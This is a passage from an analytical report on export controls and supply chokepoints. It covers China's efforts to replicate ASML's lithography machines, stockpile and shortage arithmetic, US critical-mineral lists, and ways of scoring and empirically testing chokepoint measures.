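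Chinese firms have responded with research as well as new purchases. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms raised domestic research and development in response to the semiconductor controls. This supports the argument about incentives, but higher spending doesn't show that the research succeeded.

The same incentive applies when China controls the chokepoint. After it cut off rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan assembled a 100 billion yen ($1.2 billion) package for foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes. Japan's dependence on China fell from over 90 percent to 60 percent, according to USCC. But Rhodium Group's *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining* suggests that the effort also sped up magnet makers' move to other countries, where they could use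 Chinese materials freely.

### When a guaranteed market is not enough

A guaranteed market helps most when lack of profit kept entrants away. It does less for a company that doesn't know how to make the product. Rhodium Group finds that in mineral supply chains, subsidies work reasonably well for mining and refining but would struggle to sustain hundreds of intermediate products, such as wafers, LEDs and battery materials. These products require experienced workers, specialised suppliers and deep technical knowledge, and they earn low margins. Demand is still necessary, and Rhodium Group recommends giving new producers privileged access to large, predictable markets. China also dominates the production of wafers and LEDs from gallium, so the plants in Australia and Greece would leave their customers dependent on China at the next stage unless producers elsewhere learned to make those products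 too.

The argument applies more strongly to advanced chips. Even before the controls, high margins gave companies a reason to enter, and those that tried did not break the near-monopolies. Guaranteed Chinese customers make the reward larger and more certain, but they don't help engineers work out why a batch of chips failed.

Demand can also help a supplier gain know-how. A supplier with steady orders can stay in business while it learns from its mistakes, and a customer like Huawei can lend its own engineers. Chinese chip suppliers had subsidies before the controls but few demanding customers to learn from. Such learning helps most when the supplier lacks a skill that the customer has or that production experience can teach. It helps less when the process also depends on equipment that neither company can buy or build.

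## How long replication takes

Even a new supplier with money, customers and the right skills needs time, and the target has to manage in the meantime. The time to replicate is counted from the loss of access and can include four stages. Engineers first design the product or work out how someone else makes it. They then build one working unit. Next they raise the yield, which is the fraction of output good enough to use, until production is worth the cost. Finally, the supplier adds capacity until it can meet demand.

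A company can succeed at one stage and still be far from the next. The Chinese company SMEE makes lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers with light. It built a prototype for 90-nanometre chips in 2011 but has sold hardly any of these machines since, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026).

The time to replicate also depends on when a country starts. If it begins work before it loses access, the wait after the control takes effect can be much shorter than the time the product takes to develop.

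### Stocks and the length of a shortage

The harm from a delay depends on the target's stocks and on how far it can cut its use of the input. Suppose a control removes 90 percent of supply, and users can get by on 60 percent of their normal consumption. The remaining 10 percent of supply leaves them short by half of a normal month's use each month. If they hold stocks equal to six months of normal use, the stocks fill this gap for 6/0.5 = 12 months.

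The table compares two inputs that differ only in the timing of new supply, which grows evenly from zero to the full 90 percent.

| | Slow replication | Fast replication |
|---|---|---|
| New supply begins | Month 36 | Month 6 |
| New supply replaces the full 90% | Month 60 | Month 18 |
| New supply covers essential demand | About month 49 | About month 13 |
| Shortage | Month 12 to about month 49 | None |

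The controlled share is 90 percent in both cases. In the slow case, users go without for about three years. In the fast case, new supply starts to shrink the gap in month 6, and users draw only 4.7 months' worth from their stocks before the gap closes.

To avoid any shortage in the slow case, users would need about 21 months of stocks. It would also help if they could get by on 30 percent of normal use, because the same six months of stocks would then last until month 30, and the shortage would end around month 41. But the calculation assumes that users cut back on the first day. If they keep using the normal amount, perhaps because they expect the control to end soon, the stocks run out in less than seven months.

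The controlled share still determines the size of the initial gap. If it were 40 percent or less, the remaining suppliers would cover essential demand from the start, and the time to replicate would hardly matter.

### How long extreme-ultraviolet lithography took

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and each costs around $250 million. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) explains that lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into a 200,000°C plasma that gives off EUV light. Mirrors that take months to make then focus the light.

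Each EUV lithography machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says building a machine is only part of the difficulty. The optics, light source and precision controls also have to run stably for long periods.

How long ASML took depends on where the count begins. The table combines dates from Low and colleagues with the date ASML gave Reuters for its first prototype.

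| Year | Milestone | Years until commercial 5-nanometre chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | An industry consortium begins commercial development | 23 |
| 2001 | ASML builds its first working prototype | 19 |
| 2006 | ASML ships the first demonstration machine | 14 |
| 2010 | ASML completes its first full prototype | 10 |
| 2017 | ASML ships its first machine for high-volume production | 3 |
| 2019 | Chipmakers sell 7-nanometre chips made with EUV | 1 |
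| 2020 | The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC produces 5-nanometre chips with EUV | 0 |

The length of replication also depends on which end point is used. ASML took 16 years to get from its first working prototype to a machine fit for volume production, and chipmakers took another two to bring chips made with it to market.

Low and colleagues use these intervals to forecast when China will make 5-nanometre chips in commercial volume on its own EUV machines. Counting 23 years from 2015, when a Chinese industrial plan first set EUV as a goal, gives 2038. Counting from 2021, when serious development began, gives 2044. They also compare a Chinese prototype completed in 2025 with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which gives 2037 to 2039. They therefore recommend the late 2030s as a starting point for any forecast. But if the prototype is closer to ASML's 2001 machine, the same method gives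 2044.

All these dates come from one company, ASML, which was also the first to try. A follower can avoid approaches that ASML tried and dropped, such as using xenon instead of tin. China can also hire ASML's former engineers, steal its secrets and take apart its older machines. Its third national chip fund aims to invest $48 billion, with lithography among its targets. Increasingly capable AI could also speed up the software and simulation work.

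Other differences favour ASML. Its suppliers, such as the German optics company Zeiss, already led the world before they worked on EUV. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML and tested its machines in their own factories. Chinese chipmakers have less experience at the frontier, and export controls deny them some of the other tools they need to test an EUV machine properly. Chinese producers also supply less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings for several older kinds of lithography. The late 2030s is a reasonable central estimate, but the margin is wide on both sides because nobody has measured how much time any of these factors adds or saves.

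### The Chinese prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished building an EUV prototype early that year. It produced EUV light but had made no working chips. The prototype was many times larger than ASML's machines and contained parts salvaged from older ASML equipment or bought second-hand through intermediaries. The engineers' main difficulty was obtaining optics as good as Zeiss's. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

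The team had a partly working first unit but could not yet build many copies because it relied on salvaged parts. Even if the team makes a chip in 2030, it will still have to raise the yield and build machines in quantity.

There was little public sign of change by late 2026. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) described an EUV prototype that had still produced no chips. In October a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt prototype EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the company claims 90 percent of the parts are Chinese, and that mass production is three to five years away. A light source is only one component of a lithography machine, and this one is far too weak for commercial use. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China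 can develop a viable machine within ten years.

Secrecy makes this evidence weak. The Shenzhen team finished its prototype and kept working for most of a year before any news of it came out, and the team may have made unreported progress since.

### Making do with older machines

Chinese chipmakers use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. The most advanced of these are immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print smaller patterns. A factory can use them to make chips as advanced as 7 nanometres by exposing the same layer of a chip several times, as SMIC did for Huawei. Each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of a defect.

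China could do this because it had imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. It still accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. The machines wear out slowly, so factories can keep producing after a control begins, but they can't expand without imports or Chinese replacements.

Chinese replacements are starting to appear. By July 2026 a state-owned company, Aishengna, had begun producing immersion DUV machines, according to Potkin in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. It planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027. James compares the five with ASML's 130 a year. JP Morgan analysts said high-volume manufacturing requires yield, precision, speed and reliability "over thousands of wafer runs".

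Forecasts for DUV use different end points. Low and colleagues expect chipmakers to be using Chinese immersion machines to produce 7-nanometre chips on a large commercial scale in the mid-2030s. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS expect China to reach high-volume manufacturing of immersion machines within two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Both forecasts could be right, because China could manufacture the machines in high volume before chipmakers use them to produce 7-nanometre chips on that scale.

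### China's list of 35 technologies

A broader record of replication begins in 2018, when the Chinese state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* published articles on 35 technologies that China depended on foreigners to supply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed the series and translated an official summary of it. China depended most acutely on high-end electronic components and special steel alloys that one or a few companies in the United States or other democracies dominated. Like Baums, CSET found that Chinese firms often preferred foreign parts. Many inventions from Chinese universities never reached the market.

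Zhang's *China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies* (2025) translates a Chinese article that counts domestic substitution in "over 21 areas". *China’s 35 Critical Technologies*, a DiskMFR company blog post from about 2023, had already counted at least 21 from public announcements.

The standard behind these counts is loose. Zhang writes in the introduction that China has broken foreign monopolies in 60 to 70 percent of the 35 technologies, which would be 21 to 24 of them. The translated article gives the same percentage for technologies with "meaningful breakthroughs or partial progress", which is a much lower standard.

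Some entries would meet a strict standard. Chinese makers of lidar, the laser sensors used in self-driving cars, compete worldwide, and Chinese steel is in the landing gear of the C919 airliner. But the article lists tactile sensors as fully or almost fully replaced, while describing Chinese versions only as closing the gap with Japan. It also credits SMEE with delivering immersion machines for 28-nanometre chips, but Low and colleagues find that the evidence for these machines is mostly statements and industry rumours.

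The article lists EUV machines and electron microscopes among the technologies that foreign companies still dominate, and China imports over 90 percent of its high-end scientific instruments. China has clearly replaced several of the 35 technologies, but neither count is reliable. The counts also don't include when work on each technology began or when users switched, so nobody can calculate replication times from them.

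A country can learn to make a product and still import most of it, as in a case described by The Asymmetric, a newsletter on Chinese industry. In 2011 China's science ministry started a project to make ballpoint pen tips, which the country imported. A state-owned steelmaker succeeded after five years and 60 million yuan of state funding. Years later China still reportedly imported 80 percent of its ballpoints. The new tips didn't work well with pen makers' Swiss machine tools or their German and Japanese inks, and pens use so little steel that mills had no reason to set up a production line.

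Requiring imports to stop is too strict a test of replication, though, because pen makers could keep buying foreign tips when nobody had cut them off. An export control would have forced them to adapt their machines to domestic tips, which the steelmaker already knew how to make. A fairer test is whether users could switch to enough of the domestic version before their stocks ran out.

### Artillery shells

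Expansion can take years even for a product that a country already makes. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States was producing 14,500 standard 155-millimetre artillery shells a month. The army wanted more than 100,000. Four years later, after Congress had provided nearly $5 billion, output had reached 40,000 a month, according to Krishnan. That increase was only 30 percent of what the army had planned.

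The United States had a proven design, working factories and a guaranteed buyer, so only the last stage remained. Krishnan attributes the delay to a lack of capacity to make explosives, propellants and shell casings. The country had stopped making TNT in 1986 and had since bought it from Russia and Ukraine, so the war cut off an input just as demand rose. By comparison, American mask factories quadrupled their N95 output within a year in 2020.

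The 40,000 figure is a single measurement, so it doesn't show whether output rose steadily or jumped and then stalled, or how much of the four years was spent waiting for contracts rather than on construction. The case is good evidence that money and demand can't quickly make up for missing suppliers, but a poor basis for estimating how long any particular plant takes to build.

### Forecasts and their record

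Planners have often been too optimistic. The Chinese government commissioned SMEE in 2002 to develop a non-immersion DUV machine, but the project fell well short and the government had to start another in 2008. The EUV project's official target is two years earlier than insiders consider realistic. But planners sometimes meet their targets. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that the Chinese firm Yuliangsheng aimed to mass-produce immersion machines as early as 2027. Aishengna, which absorbed Yuliangsheng's teams, began production in 2026, although only of a few machines that need more testing.

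Outside experts have erred in the other direction, underestimating China's progress. American officials expected to hold Chinese chipmakers at 14 nanometres, but SMIC reached 7. In April 2025 Fouquet said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, when the Shenzhen prototype was already producing light. He may still be right, because he didn't say whether he meant a prototype or a commercial machine.

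Vague wording makes many forecasts impossible to score. Low and colleagues point to a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when China will make a "fully functional" EUV machine. One prototype might meet that description years before any factory could use such machines. They make the same objection to chip analyst Dylan Patel's prediction that China will have "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030, since ASML's own machines were arguably pre-commercial for 13 years.

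RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (2026) compared predictions from an expert workshop and a larger crowd of forecasters on whether China could produce advanced lithography equipment by 2026 and by 2030. The experts, who stressed how little time China had, were slightly more accurate. This is weak evidence that experts forecast better in general, because "not yet" is usually the right answer over such a short period. The 2030 forecasts will be a harder test.

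Many people who offer estimates have a stake in them. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that Chinese announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that its controls are futile. Prototypes also help state-backed projects attract funding. ASML has reason to reassure investors. Its shares fell 8 percent on the day news of the Chinese immersion machines appeared.

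Low and colleagues recommend watching chipmakers' actions rather than toolmakers' announcements. A chipmaker risks its output when it installs an unproven machine, so regular use by SMIC would be much stronger evidence than another prototype.

### Matching a standard and catching a leader

In November 2026 Fouquet, ASML's CEO, estimated that China was 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chip technology because it lacked EUV machines. He had given the same estimate in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. In September 2026 the head of Zeiss put the EUV gap at about 15 years, according to Rahmoune's *Machine EUV* (2026).

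A country that is 15 years behind won't necessarily need 15 years to reach the leader's present level, and when it gets there the leader will have moved on. Let G be the gap in years, and let r be the number of years of the leader's past progress that the follower covers in one year. If the leader keeps advancing at its old pace, then

time to match the leader's present level = G / r

time to catch the leader = G / (r − 1)

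Suppose the follower is 15 years behind and moves one and a half times as fast as the leader did. It matches today's technology in 10 years, but is then still 10 years behind the leader, and catches up 30 years from now. At twice the leader's pace, it matches today's technology in 7.5 years and catches up in 15. At the same pace as the leader, it matches today's technology in 15 years but never catches up.

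Fouquet's unchanged estimate would fit a follower that is only keeping pace, but a range of 10 to 15 years is too wide to show a gain of a year or two. UBS's analysts place China roughly where ASML was in 2004, a gap of 22 years, and expect volume production of immersion machines in two to five years. According to Low and colleagues, ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004 and began its main line of them in 2009, so the UBS forecast implies that China is moving at roughly ASML's pace.

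ASML has also developed eight newer generations since the 2015 platform used in the DUV machines it sells to China. Its deliveries of EUV machines are due to rise from 44 in 2025 to about 65 in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027. A Chinese company that learned to make one good EUV machine would therefore face a growing gap in the number of machines installed.

The use of the input determines whether the time that matters is how long the target needs to meet a fixed standard or how long it needs to catch up with the leader. An artillery shell that meets its specification remains useful even if an enemy has a better one, so a control on shell components stops working once the target can meet that specification. A control meant to preserve a lead in computing power can keep working after the target has copied the original machine, as long as the leader keeps improving.

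Baums reports in the Stimson Center article that chip industry managers doubt any "secret sauce" can protect a company for long. China's progress without EUV partly supports this view. Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip appeared in 2023, five years after TSMC began 7-nanometre production. But TSMC now makes 2-nanometre chips. China has had no access to EUV machines since the Netherlands blocked a sale in 2019, and seven years later it was still trying to make its first chip with an EUV machine of its own.

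## Combining the measures into a score and testing it

A government comparing hundreds of inputs needs a way to rank them, but the separate measures can produce different rankings. Official lists of critical minerals, a proposed index of national exposure and a qualitative rubric combine the measures in different ways. Their designers wanted to assess their own countries' vulnerability, but a government planning an input control can ask the same questions about its target.

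### European and American lists of critical minerals

The European Union first published a list of critical raw materials in 2011 and updates it every three years. A material must score highly on both economic importance and supply risk, as the European Commission explains. Economic importance is

EI = (A₁Q₁ + A₂Q₂ + …) × SI

A is the share of the material's use that goes to each manufacturing sector, Q is the value that sector adds to the economy, and SI is a substitution index, which is lower when good substitutes exist. If 80 percent of a metal goes to a sector that adds €100 billion and 20 percent to one that adds €50 billion, the sum of A × Q is €90 billion, and a substitution index of 0.9 lowers it to €81 billion. Only the index distinguishes a metal that the larger sector can't work without from one that slightly improves its products.

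To calculate supply risk, the Commission squares each supplying country's share and gives more weight to badly governed countries. It then lowers the score if recycling or substitutes could replace some of the supply. It considers how much of each substitute the world produces and whether the substitute is itself critical. The governance weighting captures the risk of coups and strikes better than the risk of deliberate export controls. A Chinese analyst who applied it to chipmaking machines would rate ASML's as less risky because the Netherlands is well governed. Neither score accounts for spare capacity or the time a new producer would need.

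For its 2025 list, the US Geological Survey (USGS) replaced indicators of this kind with estimates of economic loss. Nassar, Pineault and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals*, modelled over 1,200 scenarios for 84 mineral products. In each scenario, one producing country stops supplying one mineral to the United States for a year. The price then rises until the quantity buyers want equals the quantity on offer, each measured as a fraction of the old quantity:

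(P1/P0)^(−Ed) = (P1/P0)^Es − n

Here n is the American imports lost, divided by the sum of those imports and all production outside the restricting country. Suppose China makes 990 of the world's 1,000 tonnes of a metal, other countries make the other 10, and the United States buys 10 tonnes from China. Then n is 10/20, or 50 percent. If China instead makes 910 tonnes and other countries make 90, n is 10/100, or 10 percent, even though China's share is still above 90 percent. If outside producers can't expand, Es is zero, and the price rises as in the withholding model, with n in place of the controlled share. With an elasticity of demand of 0.5, the price quadruples in the first case but rises by only 23 percent in the second.

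Outside producers in the model can expand only up to their spare capacity, which takes six months to bring into use. Beyond that point, the price rises until demand matches supply. The model then calculates how 402 American industries would rearrange their production with less of the mineral, and how much GDP would fall. Nassar and colleagues multiply each loss by the probability that the country imposes the restriction. They set the probability at 100 percent for minerals that China had already restricted, and estimate the rest from past trade barriers.

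| Mineral and restricting country | Loss of US GDP if it happens | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium, South Africa | $64.3 billion | 4% | $2.5 billion |
| Niobium, Brazil | $10.4 billion | 4% | $390 million |
| Samarium, China | $4.5 billion | 100% | $4.5 billion |
| Potash, Canada | $2.5 billion | 11% | $270 million |
| Gallium, China | $1.4 billion | 100% | $1.4 billion |
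| Refined copper, Chile | $0.9 billion | 4% | $31 million |

The target of a control cares about the expected loss, while a government planning one should look at the loss if it happens, because that government will decide whether to act. The choice of measure greatly affects the ranking. Losing Chinese gallium would cost only 1.6 times as much as losing Chilean copper, but the expected loss is about 45 times as large.

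Samarium's place at the top also depends on an assumed price cap. The modelled prices of samarium and three other rare earths rose so high that Nassar and colleagues had to cap them at a level that would wipe out a consuming industry's entire value added. Higher prices account for about half of samarium's estimated cost.

China's ban on gallium sales to the United States offers a rough check of the model. The estimated loss of $1.4 billion comes mainly from lower semiconductor output, but American gallium consumption held steady under the ban. The model assumes that China can stop other countries from reselling its minerals to American buyers, so it describes a tighter cutoff than the real one. The consumption figures also leave out companies that import gallium in wafers. Even so, a forecast based on the model would probably have overstated the harm.

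Nassar and colleagues recommended listing any mineral with an expected loss above $2 million a year, or with a single American producer. This would have added six minerals, including copper and potash, and dropped arsenic and tellurium. According to USGS, the final list, announced in the Federal Register (2025), kept all 50 earlier minerals and added ten.

### Krishnan's exposure index

Krishnan proposes a Chokepoint Exposure Index, meant to give the percentage of American GDP at risk because adversaries control critical inputs. An input counts only if it passes three filters:

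- A single country or small bloc controls over 40 percent of world supply.
- The dominant supplier is an adversary.
- Fewer than three qualified alternatives exist, and switching takes more than 12 months.

The index adds up P × M × D × S for every input that passes, and divides the total by GDP. P is the probability that the adversary restricts the input, D is the output lost directly, and M is a multiplier for effects on other industries. S is 1 when there are no alternatives and falls towards 0 as it gets easier for buyers to switch.

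If D is $20 billion, M is 2, P is 0.5 and S is 0.8, the input adds $16 billion to the total. If a third alternative qualifies, that contribution drops to zero, however small the new supplier is. Cutoffs make an index easy to apply, but they discard information about how far each input is from the cutoff. The adversary filter would probably also exclude South African rhodium, whose loss would be the costliest in the USGS table.

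Krishnan takes the multiplier M from the column sums of (I − A)⁻¹, the matrix used for look-through exposure. A column sum gives the total output, at every stage of the supply chain, that goes into a dollar of one sector's product. It therefore measures how a stoppage affects the sector's suppliers, but Krishnan wants to measure the harm to its customers. Total output also counts the same value again each time goods pass from one firm to the next, while GDP counts it once, so the result isn't a true percentage of GDP.

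Krishnan puts the index at 3 to 4 percent of GDP, or $0.9 to $1.3 trillion, but offers this only as an order of magnitude. The expected losses that Nassar and colleagues calculated for all 84 minerals add up to about $20 billion, less than 0.1 percent of GDP. Krishnan's total includes products such as chips and medicines, and Nassar and colleagues warn that their results don't add up to the effect of several disruptions at once. Part of the gap probably also comes from Krishnan's assumption that production stops when an input is missing. Germany's experience without Russian gas suggests that this assumption overstates the harm from a partial cutoff.

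### The concentration threshold

To measure concentration, Krishnan uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index without the square root, so that a single supplier scores 10,000. He treats a score above 2,500 as highly concentrated and attributes this standard to the American antitrust agencies. That threshold comes from the agencies' 2010 merger guidelines and is out of date, because the 2023 guidelines lowered it to 1,800 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). According to the Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, the agencies had used 1,800 from 1982 until 2010 and decided to return to it. In the memo *Merger Guidelines*, Federal Trade Commission chairman Ferguson (2025) kept the 2023 guidelines in effect.

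The correction changes which inputs qualify. Suppose one country has 45 percent of supply and eleven others have 5 percent each. The index is 45² + (11 × 5²) = 2,300, which is highly concentrated under the current guidelines but not under the old ones. With the lower threshold, the concentration test adds almost nothing to Krishnan's 40 percent filter, because a single share above 42.4 percent pushes the index past 1,800.

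Neither number has a special meaning for input controls. The agencies presume a merger is harmful when the index is above the threshold and the merger raises it by more than 100 points. To choose a better threshold for chokepoints, an analyst would have to compare past controls that hurt with those that didn't.

### Surge capacity and the harmonic mean

Krishnan's companion measure, mobilization elasticity, estimates how much the United States could raise output of a critical good within six months. It starts with the growth in output after a past shock. American production of 155-millimetre shells went from 14,500 a month to about 15,200 in the first six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, which gives a score of 0.05. The United States made almost no magnets to begin with, so for them Krishnan instead uses the share of demand that new plants could meet.

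If the price rose, Krishnan then reduces the score by the price rise divided by the largest rise buyers could accept. Krishnan sets this limit at 200 percent for weapons, 100 percent for hospital supplies and 50 percent for goods with many private buyers. Shell prices rose by 15 percent, so the score falls by 15/200, to 0.046. Transformer prices rose by 77 percent, above the 50 percent limit, so their score falls to zero.

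| Good | Score before price adjustment | Score after price adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 155-millimetre shells | 0.05 | 0.046 |
| Javelin missiles | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| N95 masks | 2.30 | 0 |
| Rare-earth magnets | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| Large power transformers | 0.02 | 0 |
| Simple average | 0.49 | 0.025 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.045 | 0 |

The harmonic mean is the number of goods divided by the sum of 1/score, so the lowest scores dominate it. Krishnan wanted such a rule because a single high score can lift a simple average too much. Masks alone bring the simple average close to his target of 0.50, even though output of the other four goods could hardly grow.

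A harmonic mean falls to zero as soon as one score does. Krishnan avoids this in the headline figure of 0.045 by using the scores before the price adjustment and leaving out four goods with scores at or near zero, including Stinger missiles and the most advanced chips. The figure therefore excludes the worst cases. If it included them, it would stay at zero even if every other good improved. Krishnan also proposes a review whenever any good scores below 0.15, which works better because it needs no average.

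### The Hoover rubric

In *Critical Conditions*, a Hoover Institution essay, Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki (2026) ask analysts to rate a dependency on four layers and then reach an overall judgment, without using a numerical formula. The first layer maps where the good is made and used. The second covers the risk from an adversary that supplies the good, and the third covers the risk from other suppliers that an adversary could coerce or sabotage. The fourth covers how well the market could adapt.

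| Layer | Gallium | LOGINK | Copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic mapping | High | Medium-high | Low |
| Direct dependency | High | High | Low-medium |
| Indirect dependency | Low | High | Low-medium |
| Adaptive capacity | Medium | Low-medium | High |
| Overall criticality | Medium, trending higher | High | Low |

Bromley and colleagues give gallium only a medium rating despite China's near-monopoly, because they treat actual adaptation as the strongest evidence. They found no public sign that the controls had halted production of gallium-based defence equipment. They also note that China controls about 90 percent of the specialised resin that new plants elsewhere need to extract the metal, a weakness that a table of gallium producers would not show.

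LOGINK is a logistics platform that China's transport ministry offers to ports for free. Bromley and colleagues worry mainly about the information it gives China, such as which routes buyers use to get around an export control, so a high rating for LOGINK doesn't mean that withdrawing it would cause a large and lasting loss. They estimate that an allied replacement could take five years, mostly because enough ports would have to join.

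China refines about half of the world's copper, so copper would pass Krishnan's filters for share and adversary control. Bromley and colleagues rate it low because many countries mine and refine copper, and users can replace it with aluminium in some wiring. They recommend no action, whereas Nassar and colleagues' calculations put copper on the American list. The disagreement is partly about what a rating is for. A $2 million cutoff produces a long list of minerals to watch, but Bromley and colleagues want to reserve high ratings for a few urgent cases.

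Without a rule for combining the layers, two analysts could agree on all four ratings and still reach different verdicts. The rubric is also hard to test on gallium, because the market's response to the controls helped determine the rating. A fair test would use ratings made before a control began. Bromley and colleagues do, though, list events that would raise gallium's rating to high, including delays at defence contractors and the expiry of China's suspension of its ban.

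### Adding and multiplying scores

An analyst can score each measure from 0 to 1, with 1 most favourable to the controller, and then average or multiply the scores. The table shows this for three invented inputs.

| Input | Controlled share | Difficulty of substitution | Cost of entry | Time to replicate | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dye | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.030 |
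| Metal | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.048 |
| Valve | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.151 |

By share alone, the order is dye, metal, valve. The average puts the valve second, and the product reverses the original order completely.

The dye is a poor choice for a control because nearly every buyer could switch to another dye. Its plants are expensive and slow to build, but nobody would need to build one. An average hides this weakness because high scores on the other measures offset the low one. In a score for a whole country's security, an average understates the risk because many safe inputs outweigh a single input with no substitute.

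Multiplying the measures assumes that the controller needs every advantage, so a score near zero on one nearly cancels the rest. That is reasonable for substitutability but less so for the cost of entry, since a cheap plant is little help to a rival if it takes ten years to build. Cost and time also tend to rise together, so a combined score can count the same obstacle twice.

Averages also depend on weights. If substitution counts double, the valve's average rises to 0.64 and the dye's falls to 0.53, which puts the valve ahead of the dye. Doubling every score for one measure doesn't change a ranking based on multiplying the scores together, though the analyst still has to decide what a score of 0.5 means.

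An economic model like the one USGS uses doesn't need such weights, because its equations determine how share and elasticities interact. The elasticities it uses instead may be wrong, but its result is in dollars, which researchers can compare with what happened after a control. They can't check a chokepoint score of 0.65 this way, because an input's true score can't be observed.

### Why the scores are hard to test

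None of these works compares its scores with the outcomes of a large set of past controls, and such a study may not exist. Research on similar questions does use large samples. Liu and Yang related trade dependence to millions of diplomatic events, and Crosignani and colleagues followed the suppliers of 732 restricted Chinese organisations, but neither study ranks inputs by how much harm their loss caused.

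Mertens addresses a closer subject and derives conditions for four types of chokepoint, which arise from network effects, technological advantages, localised raw materials and dominant buyers, using case studies as evidence. IFPEN, a French energy research institute, notes that many articles on critical materials question the usual indicators and call for empirical evidence. It has started a doctoral project on whether the concentration of production is a relevant indicator of supply risk. In *Technological Chokepoints*, Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026) score dependencies by exposure, strategic importance and the feasibility of intervention, but say their framework isn't meant to predict supply shocks.

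A sample of only past controls would be biased. If a target gives in to a threat, no control is imposed, so the sample would miss the most powerful threats. Governments also impose controls where they expect them to work. Suppose they act only when they hold at least 90 percent of supply. Shares in the sample would then range only from 90 to 100 percent, and most differences in outcome would have other causes. A researcher would conclude that share hardly matters, even if a control with a 20 percent share would always fail.

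This bias makes share alone look like a poor predictor, so the historical cases should be read with care. Governments with a moderate share may also impose controls only when buyers have no substitute, which would make controls based on smaller shares look unusually effective.

A control's effect also depends on enforcement. Bromley and colleagues name Belgium, Germany and Canada as channels through which gallium may have reached American buyers despite the ban. If officials closed those channels, the same controlled share would have a larger effect. Prices also change for unrelated reasons. Copper reached record highs in 2025 and 2026 although China had imposed no control on it, so a price rise after a control is weak evidence of the control's effect without a comparison.

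Even the choice of price can change the result of the test. Figures for the rise in gallium prices range from 59 percent for the average American import to the 365 percent that Krishnan reports for Europe. A researcher who chose a figure after seeing the scores could make almost any forecast look good.

### Finding threats in earnings calls

Companies sometimes discuss threats that governments never carry out. Clayton and colleagues therefore used large language models to read analysts' reports and transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives answer investors' questions. The models identify the firm under pressure, the instrument (such as a tariff or an export control) and the firm's response. This works in near real time and doesn't require researchers to list every possible demand in advance.

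Western firms mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. American firms said tariffs had hurt them overall and that they planned to raise prices. These statements show how firms respond to pressure, including pressure customs data would miss.

The method recovers only part of the missing record. Companies may never hear about threats that one government makes privately to another, and many important suppliers are state-owned or don't hold earnings calls. Executives may also blame a government for losses that had other causes. Researchers could reduce errors by checking a sample of the models' classifications by hand, but they would still need separate data on how much each firm lost.

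### A test that researchers could run

A better test would start with a list of export restrictions from a database such as Global Trade Alert, which Sim and colleagues use to show the growth of trade measures. For each restriction, researchers would calculate the controlled share and the other measures using only information from before it took effect. They would choose the outcomes in advance, such as the target's price, its consumption and the time until supply recovered. They would then compare them with the same outcomes for similar inputs that nobody restricted.

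Adding accidents and plant closures to the test could reduce the selection problem, because no government chose them for their chance of success. In an example Krishnan describes, the drug company Intas closed a factory in February 2023 after an inspection by regulators. The factory had supplied about half of the United States' cisplatin, a cancer drug. Six months later, supply was still about 30 percent below normal, but the price had risen by only about 25 percent.

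Taken at face value, those figures imply an elasticity of demand of about 1.6, which would mean hospitals could easily do without the drug. The price probably didn't rise enough to balance supply and demand, and patients bore the shortage. So the test would have to include quantities as well as prices. Accidents are also an imperfect substitute for controls, because buyers who expect a factory to reopen have less reason to invest in a replacement.

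The researchers would then fit one forecasting rule using share alone and another using all the measures, and test both on episodes they had set aside. If the share-only rule ranked the losses just as well, that would be evidence against the claim that the other measures matter more.

A smaller trial could use the minerals that China has already restricted. Nassar and colleagues list 17, with estimated losses ranging from almost nothing for tellurium to $4.5 billion for samarium. One government imposed all the restrictions within a few years, so enforcement may vary less than it would across countries. The trial would reveal little about share, because China dominates production of most of these minerals. China also later suspended some of the controls, which shortened the period in which losses could appear.

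## Counting the actors able to train at a capability level

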